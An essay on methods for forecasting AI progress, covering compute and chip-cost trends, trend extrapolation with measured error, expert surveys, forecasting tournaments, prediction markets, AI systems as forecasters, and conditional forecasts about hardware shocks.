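Compute grows because companies spend more and because each dollar buys more. Whitfill and colleagues let spending slow down but assume that the compute a dollar buys keeps improving at the rate of 2018 to 2025. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, doubts that the two can be separated. He argued in a forum discussion that better chips require ever more money and researchers. In his view, if AI chip sales stop growing, the research budgets of Nvidia and its suppliers will stop growing too, and efficiency gains could then drop to near zero.

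Genewein and colleagues estimate that if spending grows 2.5-fold a year and the compute a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold, total compute grows 3.75-fold and the horizon doubles every 7.1 months. If spending growth halves, to 1.58-fold, and chips keep improving at the same rate, the horizon takes 10.9 months to double. If chip improvement also slows by half, it takes 14.2 months.

Todd acknowledged that sales of phones and other devices might pay for enough chip research to keep efficiency improving. That was a good counterargument in 2025, when AI used only a small share of the world's advanced logic chips, but it gets weaker as AI chips take up more of the newest factories' capacity. Still, a new chip takes years to develop, so a drop in spending would affect efficiency only after a delay, and Todd's objection therefore matters much more for a forecast of 2036 than for one of 2028.

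### Moving chips between uses

A company that is short of chips can protect its research compute by raising prices, limiting how much each customer uses, or delaying a product that needs a lot of compute. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026. Moving all of that to research would have given the company at most 37% more research compute, equal to less than three months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. A company that used half its compute for customers could double its research compute, equal to six months of growth at that rate. Either company could do this only once, and it would lose the revenue that pays for new chips.

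A company can also move compute from experiments to training. The model handles this badly because it assumes that each takes a fixed share of compute. Whitfill and colleagues show that, with their estimates, changes in the shares wouldn't matter much if training took up about 51% of research compute. But elsewhere in the paper they assume that training takes only a tenth, which is close to OpenAI's share in 2024.

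If a company's total research compute doesn't grow for a year but the company raises the share for training from 10% to 20%, its training compute doubles, while its compute for experiments falls by only a ninth. By the model's formula, the time horizon then gets about 30% longer, which equals two to three months of normal progress. Capability can therefore keep rising for a while after compute stops growing, although having less compute for experiments will slow later improvements in algorithms.

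Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by devoting a larger share of their compute to training, even if their total compute grew more slowly. If the total grows 2.2-fold a year, a training share that starts at 10% has to rise to 23% after one year and 52% after two. In the third year it would have to exceed 100%. Cheaper chips would allow the shift to go on longer, but eventually training compute could grow no faster than the total. Its growth would then drop from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, even if nothing had changed in the chip market.

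## Trend extrapolation with measured error

A forecaster who can't tell whether growth in compute will slow, or how much that would matter, can still extend the trend and measure how far such forecasts have missed. This requires a long enough record in a stable unit, but no theory of what drives the trend. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives how large the misses should be and checks the answer on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fiber and beer.

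### How errors grow with lead time

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random step. The standard deviation of these steps, *K*, is the technology's yearly volatility. If *K* is 0.1, costs in a typical year end up about 10% above or below where the drift alone would have taken them. To forecast, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest log cost and add the average past yearly change for each year ahead.

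Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. The random steps pile up, although they partly cancel, so their share of the error variance grows in proportion to the lead time *t*. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from only *m* past yearly changes. A mistake in the drift repeats every year, so its share of the variance grows with the square of *t*. Together they give

error variance ≈ *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

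The typical error is the square root of this. In multiples of *K*, it comes to:

| Lead time | 6 yearly changes | 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 2 years | 1.63 | 1.46 |
| 5 years | 3.03 | 2.42 |
| 10 years | 5.16 | 3.65 |

When the drift is estimated from six yearly changes, the typical forecast error is 2.8 times as large at five years as at one year, and 4.8 times as large at ten years. More than 60% of the ten-year variance comes from error in the estimated drift, so a longer record helps most with long forecasts.

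A short record also gives a poor estimate of *K*. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond multiply the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which makes the typical error 29% larger with six changes and doesn't work with three or fewer.

### The test on 53 technologies

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, starting from each possible past year and using only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with lead time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the random steps cancel less than independent steps would. Applying the same correction for this to every technology brought the predicted errors close to the real ones. With six yearly changes, the correction raises the ratio of five-year to one-year errors from 2.8 to about 3.6.

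In their data, the price of a transistor fell by about 40% a year, with a *K* of 0.24. A ten-year forecast based on 37 yearly changes would show the price falling about 150-fold, with a typical error of a factor of 3.2 after the correction, equal to only 2.3 years of progress at that pace. This is strong evidence that a long forecast can be useful without a theory, at least for the cost of a well-defined product.

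The test was somewhat biased in the method's favor, however. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to drop. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to be too optimistic.

### By date or by production

An older rule, Wright's law, relates cost to cumulative production instead of time, with cost falling by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it for airplanes in 1936. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared it with extrapolation by date and four other formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but extrapolation by date was almost as good.

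The two methods nearly tie because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case that Nagy and colleagues examined. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, and cumulative production doubles every three years. Cost then falls by about 7% a year, and both methods give the same forecast. They disagree only when the growth of production changes. If cumulative production began to double every 18 months, a forecast based on production would have cost falling by about 14% a year, while a forecast based on date would stay at 7%.

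Forecasting from production is also harder in practice, because the forecaster first has to predict production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, avoided this problem in their tests by assuming that future production was known. They also showed that forecasters can measure the effect of production precisely only if production grows unevenly.

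American military production grew unevenly during the Second World War, and demand depended mostly on the war rather than on falling prices. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) studied this production and found that experience and the passage of time each contributed roughly half of the fall in costs.

Nobody has shown that the same split holds for AI chips, but if it did, it would change long forecasts a lot. If growth in cumulative chip production halved on a logarithmic scale, the compute a dollar buys would grow about 1.36-fold a year instead of the 1.5-fold that Genewein and colleagues estimate. The difference would be 10% after one year. After ten years, a dollar would buy 21 times as much compute as at the start, instead of 58 times.

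### The chess forecast

Trend extrapolation has one famous success in AI. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the strength of the best chess programs since 1965, as measured by Elo ratings calculated from game results, and extended the line. It reached the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat him that year under standard tournament time controls, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* recounts.

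Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this an exception among AI forecasts and suggest that it worked because the target was so specific. Programs and people were rated on the same widely accepted scale, so it was clear what rating a program had to reach. The forecast also looked only two years ahead and drew on 30 years of data, so by the formula, uncertainty about the drift would have added only about 7% to the error variance.

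The main cause of progress was steady too. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, attributes the climb to a few good ideas and especially to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore. After the match, Levy (1997) compared two decades of predictions with extrapolations by year and by positions examined per second, which parallels the choice between extrapolating by date and by production.

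Predicting the exact year still took some luck, because a company had to decide to build a specialized machine. The chess result supports extrapolating measured performance more than it supports predicting when "human-level AI" will arrive, because there is no agreed scale with a human score for that forecast.

### Which AI trends are long enough

Training compute is the best candidate for trend extrapolation. Its current trend goes back to about 2010, which gives a forecaster about 15 yearly changes, although the latest figures for closed models are uncertain.

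The record of how much compute a dollar buys is shorter for AI chips, but a forecaster can estimate the volatility from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are more volatile, with *K* roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement on a logarithmic scale. For growth of 1.5-fold a year, this gives a *K* of about 0.33. With seven yearly changes as data, a five-year forecast would be a 7.6-fold gain with a typical error of a factor of 2.6. That means about a two-in-three chance of a gain between 3-fold and 20-fold, and correcting for runs of good and bad years would widen that range.

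Capability measures have much shorter records. The faster trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models, covered only about two yearly changes by the end of 2025, too few for the formula. Monthly scores would improve the estimate of *K* but would not solve this problem, because the estimated drift is the total change divided by the elapsed time, and its accuracy depends on how many years the record covers.

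The trend in METR's time horizons depends on the start date the forecaster chooses. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The forecaster also has to assume a shape for the curve. METR found in 2025 that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-curve, since growth has shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the data could not show where growth would level off.

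### Forecasts from 2025 and results in 2026

In late 2025 the leading model on METR's tasks was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 5.3 hours. Extending each of METR's three trends by one year gives very different forecasts:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

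Press coverage of METR's November 2026 update put the best models at about a work week, or 40 hours. The middle forecast was nearly right, but a forecaster in 2025 had no strong reason to prefer it. The comparison is also rough because METR had changed its tasks. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours on the old tasks were unreliable.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. So far the first forecast looks better, because it was too low by a factor of 1.7, while 100 hours would be too high by a factor of 2.5.

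The February measurement had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. It was so uncertain that Lee warned the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. Farmer and Lafond's method would have been vulnerable to the same measurement error, because it starts from the latest value and treats it as exact.

Combining benchmarks worked well. In 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gain 0.55 units of capability a year on a scale that combines benchmarks. Extrapolating at this rate from GPT-5 in August 2025, and converting capability to a time horizon with their formula, gives a horizon of about 38 hours in November 2026. Using the confidence interval for the rate alone gives a range of 24 to 66 hours. The agreement with METR's result is impressive for such a simple calculation, though errors in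 the rate and in the conversion could have canceled out.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also kept growing at about the forecast rate. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put that rate at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. Two other estimates fall inside that interval. Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, but that period overlaps heavily with the data behind the forecast. OpenAI's estimate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, from its own version of the index, is a better test because most of its data is new.

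Inside Anthropic, however, the company's own index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Infobae reports that the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7 times, and that METR got a higher figure because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could still have seen a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. Outsiders who extrapolate from public releases may therefore not notice a change in trend until months after it begins.

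Even when a trend continues, forecasters can misjudge what it will bring. In September 2025 Epoch AI published a study of what AI could do by 2030 if progress kept its pace. Epoch AI said that AI might not make mathematical discoveries without human help until after 2030, although leading mathematicians disagreed about the date, according to @IT's *AI開発は減速しない？*. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Its models used an average of three hours of computing per question, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*.

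### Straight lines against causal models

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the AI Futures Model, which relates time horizons to effective compute instead of the date. In an online discussion of it, a critic argued that a straight-line trend over time would forecast better until investment stopped or AI massively sped up progress.

The critic's evidence came from computer chips. Up to about 2010, the date predicted progress under Moore's law slightly better than the industry's cumulative investment did, and clearly better than its yearly revenue and investment. Someone forecasting chip progress in 1990 would probably have done better by extending the trend line than by building a causal model.

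Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't bend the trend line if a massive one would break it. Perhaps some influences slow progress and others speed it up, and they roughly cancel unless one becomes very strong. A further objection was that chips are a poor comparison. Chip costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, whereas time horizons depend on the scale of the inputs, so a forecaster should track the inputs.

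The argument that moderate changes alter the trend is sound, and the wartime data support it. The chip example can't refute it, because investment rose steadily for decades, so its effect can't be separated from that of time. But the critic may still be right about short forecasts. In the AI chip example, halving the growth of production changed the result by only 10% after a year, which is small compared with ordinary yearly volatility.

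Events in 2026 mostly favored straight-line extrapolation. The December 2025 model gave later dates than its predecessor partly because it assumed less help from AI in the meantime. METR then found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a similar mistake. Its author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but later expected it to be a decent amount faster. He had also expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were around 20 times as long.

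These are errors in particular estimates, so they don't show that causal models can't work. A causal model includes AI's contribution to research as an explicit value that forecasters can correct, which a straight line doesn't. Fitting a straight line also requires a judgment about where to start the trend, and in METR's data that choice moved a one-year forecast from 19 to 93 hours. For a year or two ahead, a recent trend is probably the better default. Over longer periods, or when a forecaster knows that an input is about to change, the causal model is more useful even if its dates are unreliable.

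### When the surprises are new

The error formula assumes that future surprises will resemble past ones. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that cost trends sometimes break, but their data include several clear breaks, so the measured errors already reflect how often breaks happened across the 53 technologies. They conclude that breaks are not so large or so common that forecasting is impossible. This is much more reassuring about technologies on average than about any single one.

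Memory chips are a recent example. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of DRAM fell by about 36% a year, with a *K* of 0.38. A two-year forecast from 2024 would have put the price at about 40% of its starting level, with a typical error of a factor of 1.9. JP Morgan estimated that DRAM prices would reach five times their 2024 level by the end of 2026, or 12 times the forecast. Under the model, the probability of a miss that large is less than one in a thousand. Even if the forecaster had expected no fall in price, the probability would have been about one in a hundred. The comparison is rough because the historical data and the bank's estimate may not measure quite the same price, but that difference would not easily explain so large a miss.

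The break in training compute around 2010 was larger still. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been about 40,000 times too low after ten years. For a miss that large to fall within two standard errors, growth in a typical year would have had to differ from its 1.5-fold average by a factor of almost five.

A forecaster could widen the error bars to allow for breaks in the trend, but the past data don't show by how much. For example, no blockade has stopped chip production in Taiwan during the years that the data on AI chips cover, so the forecaster can't estimate the probability of one from those data and has to get it from people who study Taiwan.

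## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Forecasters ask people about rare events, such as a blockade of Taiwan, but also about quantities that have a trend, such as benchmark scores, in the hope that people know something the trend line leaves out. Enough of these AI forecasts have now reached their target dates to check how accurate they were.

### From opinions to a probability

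In a survey, researchers put the same questions to many experts and usually report the median answer. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked each respondent for the dates by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and took the median of the curves.

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for precisely worded questions and can revise them as news arrives. The organizers score each forecast once they know the answer. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues called the most accurate 2% of participants in one such tournament "superforecasters", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

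In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 31 cents, anyone who thinks the event has a better than 31% chance expects to profit by buying it, so the price serves as a probability. This works poorly when little is at stake. The play-money market *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, which concerns a set of famous mathematical problems, gave a 31% chance to the years 2025 to 2029, while a second market with the same title gave 55%. The two prices may date from different days, but if serious money were involved, traders would buy in the cheaper market and sell in the other until such a gap closed.

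### How scoring works

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.09, if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Organizers average the scores over many questions, and a lower average is better.

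Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by reporting 70%, compared with 0.30 by reporting 100%.

### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had forecasters on the platform Hypermind predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks. The first forecasts came due on June 30, 2022:

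| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (expert knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Progress on the altered images was slower than the forecasters expected.

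The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50%, and Google released it on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, the same forecast would have been too high. The forecasters erred more by giving almost no chance to a jump than by underestimating the pace of steady progress.

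Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to what he expected. He had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether those were correct. By his rough estimate, a larger and better-trained model contributed about 6 points of an 18-point gain on MATH, and training on step-by-step solutions contributed about 8. On MMLU, most of the gain came from scaling up. A forecaster who tracked only compute would therefore have done much better on MMLU than on MATH.

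### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked in teams and tried to change one another's minds about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. On four AI questions, the participants gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

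| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So the participants didn't expect slow progress in every technology.

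The tournament also included questions about the inputs to AI, and these make it possible to separate errors about hardware from errors about methods. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, converted the superforecasters' median answers into doubling times. They expected the compute a dollar buys to double every 4.1 years, spending on the largest training run every 8.4 years, and the efficiency of algorithms every 1.6 years. The next table turns these into yearly growth and compares them with the estimates by Genewein and colleagues:

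| | Superforecasters, 2022 | Genewein and colleagues | Share of the error (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.18-fold | 1.5-fold | 14% |
| Spending | 1.09-fold | 2.5-fold | 48% |
| Algorithms | 1.54-fold | 3-fold | 38% |
| Effective compute | 2.0-fold | 11-fold | 100% |

Spending accounts for nearly half of the gap, and hardware as a whole for about three fifths. In contrast, most of the error in Cotra's Biological Anchors forecast was in algorithms. The comparison is a little unfair to the superforecasters, because their figures for price and spending are averages up to 2050 and growth may slow. Their figure for algorithms comes only from a question about image recognition.

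That excuse doesn't apply to their short-term answers. They expected the most expensive training run up to the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that a run had already cost more than that by 2023. Many had multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Some used old data and predicted future chip prices higher than prices at the time.

When Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Biological Anchors without changing the rest of the model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters' direct answers were even more skeptical, and inconsistent. They gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance of this happening by 2100.

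### Surveys of AI researchers

In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task in 45 years, or by about 2061. In the 2022 survey, the median was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 2047 from the 2023 survey. The forecast had barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period in which ChatGPT was released.

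The date for the full automation of labor moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. In the 2016 survey, the predicted wait for AI that outperforms people was about 120 years when researchers asked about all jobs and 45 when they asked about tasks, although Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee describe the two questions as worded to be logically equivalent. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

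Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for some versions of human-level AI fell from 50 years to five. If forecasters used all the evidence they had, their revisions would be as hard to predict as the news that prompted them. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters were slow to react to evidence, though a few large surprises could produce the same record.

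### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

The Forecasting Research Institute started a panel in 2025 to collect monthly forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who come from industry, universities and policy organizations. The second round ran from August 18 to September 15 and included 277 of these experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, 2025).

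One question in that round was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports wide disagreement about 2040, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 81% and a quarter giving 30% or less.

In November 2026, 14 months after the round began to close, an AI proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six problems still open. If the experts' 20% had been spread evenly over the months to the end of 2030, only about 5 percentage points would have fallen before the proof. One result can't show that 30% by 2040 was a bad forecast, because events with a 30% chance often happen. But the proof favors the optimists' 81% over that 30% by 2.7 to 1. If the question resolves "yes", the 81% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.04 and the 30% forecast will get 0.49.

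The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, recognizes a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A proof therefore has to appear by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030. The experts' forecast, spread over that shorter period, implied about a 7% chance that AI would produce a proof by November 2026, instead of about 5%.

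The rule will also distort the scores. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 question will resolve "no", so his 2% will earn an almost perfect score even though the proof exists. The institute took seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier solution. If it takes that long again, the 2030 question will resolve "no" as well.

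Wording caused a different problem in a question about whether AI progress would be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each description, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. A panelist certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of fellow panelists to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, but Wladawsky-Berger's December summary still reports a 23% chance of rapid progress.

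The panel's eighth round ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that both groups expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. On May 8, while the round was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

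The same experts expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every 129 days from May, it would reach eight hours around November 2026. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but their forecast is more than three years later than the trend implies.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Other AI forecasts have been too fast, so the record doesn't support moving every forecast earlier. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, the combined forecast gave a better than 75% chance that training compute for leading systems would keep doubling every 3.5 months for ten years, or grow almost elevenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Over eight years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 400. The respondents also expected the share of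 human tasks that AI could feasibly do to rise from 21.5% to 40% by 2023. That looks too fast, though there is no agreed way to count the tasks.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of research publications. Across the 69 resolved questions, the errors balanced out. The hardware result needs careful interpretation because some of those questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. It is compatible with the Persuasion Tournament, where forecasters' largest error was about how much companies would spend.

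By 2025, forecasts of benchmark scores had become fairly good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress:

| | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
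| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred. The forecasters' worst error was on revenue, which many had assumed would double or triple but which grew nearly fivefold. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on the survey's questions than people who expected it later.

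*2025 in AI predictions* found that public predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated progress. That sample is biased toward predictions of rapid progress, since people who expect little to happen in the next year rarely say so publicly.

### AI systems as forecasters

Researchers also test whether AI can do the forecasting. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. The best models of 2024 did about as well as the median forecast from the general public, which then ranked second on the leaderboard, behind the superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the public median had dropped to 22nd by October 2025, mostly because language models had overtaken it. The best human forecasters were still ahead of the models.

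Predicting scientific progress seems harder. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026, described in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They tested six models on results published after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach out of four 79% of the time. But no model correctly predicted whether an advance would happen at all more than 53% of the time, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

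All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months and the older GPT-4o by 36. Llama 3.3 had the smallest error, 4.9 months, although it was one of the weakest models at picking the right approach. Giving models more of the earlier research helped but didn't remove the problem. Newer and stronger models than GPT-5.4 now exist, so these scores may be out of date. The study's more durable finding is that identifying how a problem might be solved takes a different skill from predicting the date of the solution.

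### From short questions to long ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within three years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives several reasons to doubt that forecasters are as skilled over longer periods. Forecasters improve by seeing their mistakes, which takes too long when a question is open for 20 years. They may also learn habits that work only in the short run, such as assuming that things will change less than people think.

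Scoring can reinforce that habit. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and happens once in 50 years. A forecaster who says 2% every year gets a total Brier score of 0.98, where lower is better. One who says 0% every year gets 1.00, and is slightly ahead until the disaster happens. Because the two scores are so close, they are a poor guide to which forecaster understands rare shocks to the chip supply.

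The most direct evidence comes from the Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the long-term risks. A good short-term record therefore gives little help in choosing between people who disagree about 2100. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Prieto found no loss of accuracy on questions with longer lead times, but he only compared lead times of less than a year with lead times of about two years.

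*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* concludes that forecasting does reasonably well against the alternatives, which include expert essays, informal debate and deference to prominent people. Few of those alternatives produce claims that can be scored. Combining forecasts also improves accuracy. In the Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

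Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that all the forecasters share. If 100 forecasters make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average is a tenth as large as a typical individual's. But with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it is 71% as large, and adding more people hardly reduces it. This fits Prieto's finding that forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters. It may also explain the MATH result, since the forecasters had all seen the same few weak models.

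There is therefore good reason to prefer aggregated judgment to an individual's opinion, but little reason to prefer it to a well-measured trend. Forecasters add the most when there is no trend to extend, as with a blockade, or when they know of a change that the data don't yet show, though there is also the least evidence of how accurate their forecasts are in these cases.

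## Conditional forecasts, scenarios and warning indicators

Nobody has a track record of predicting blockades of Taiwan, but a forecaster can still work out what a blockade would do to AI progress. Conditional forecasts, scenarios and warning indicators can help people plan for hardware shocks like this even when nobody knows whether or when one will come.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that some condition holds. A forecaster who worries about hardware lists the ways chip supply might develop and estimates the chance of reaching a target under each. To get a single number, the forecaster multiplies each chance by the probability of its condition and adds up the results. In this example, for a capability target with a fixed date, all the numbers are invented:

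| Chip supply | Probability of the condition | Chance of reaching the target if it holds | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Slows | 30% | 45% | 13.5% |
| Falls sharply | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 57% |

A second forecaster accepts the three chances of reaching the target but thinks disruptions are more likely, and gives the conditions probabilities of 45%, 25% and 30%. The overall chance of reaching the target falls to about 47%. The two agree about how AI would progress under each condition, so to narrow their disagreement they need to discuss Taiwan and export controls rather than scaling laws.

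A third forecaster might think hardware hardly matters and give the target a 57% chance under all three conditions. The first and third forecasters then publish the same number. If a blockade stops chip production, the first lowers the forecast to 15% and the third leaves it at 57%. Nobody could have anticipated this difference from the published numbers alone.

The weights are the weakest part of the method, because they require an estimate of how likely a shock is. The total lies between 15% and 70% whatever the weights, so a planner who distrusts them can leave them out and check whether a decision makes sense at both ends. For the chances in the third column, a forecaster can use a model that estimates how much a slowdown in compute would delay capabilities, such as the one by Whitfill and colleagues.

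Conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones because only one of the conditions comes true, so nobody can test the forecasts in the other two rows. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes a related problem with forecasts of danger. If a high estimate leads people to reduce the risk, they can't find out whether it would have been right if they had done nothing.

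The forecaster should also state what causes the condition. If chip supply slows because AI models have stopped improving and investors have lost interest, the target is less likely than if an earthquake caused the same slowdown. Sarma and colleagues want forecasts to show how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. A forecast for that purpose needs a condition that names the choice, such as "if an export rule halves deliveries", because "if supply slows" could refer to a slowdown with any cause.

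### How planners build scenarios

Scenarios usually come without probabilities, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues class scenario analysis as an auxiliary technique, separate from both statistical forecasting and expert judgment. Planners mainly use it to stress-test policies, imagining a policy in each scenario and looking for the ones where it fails.

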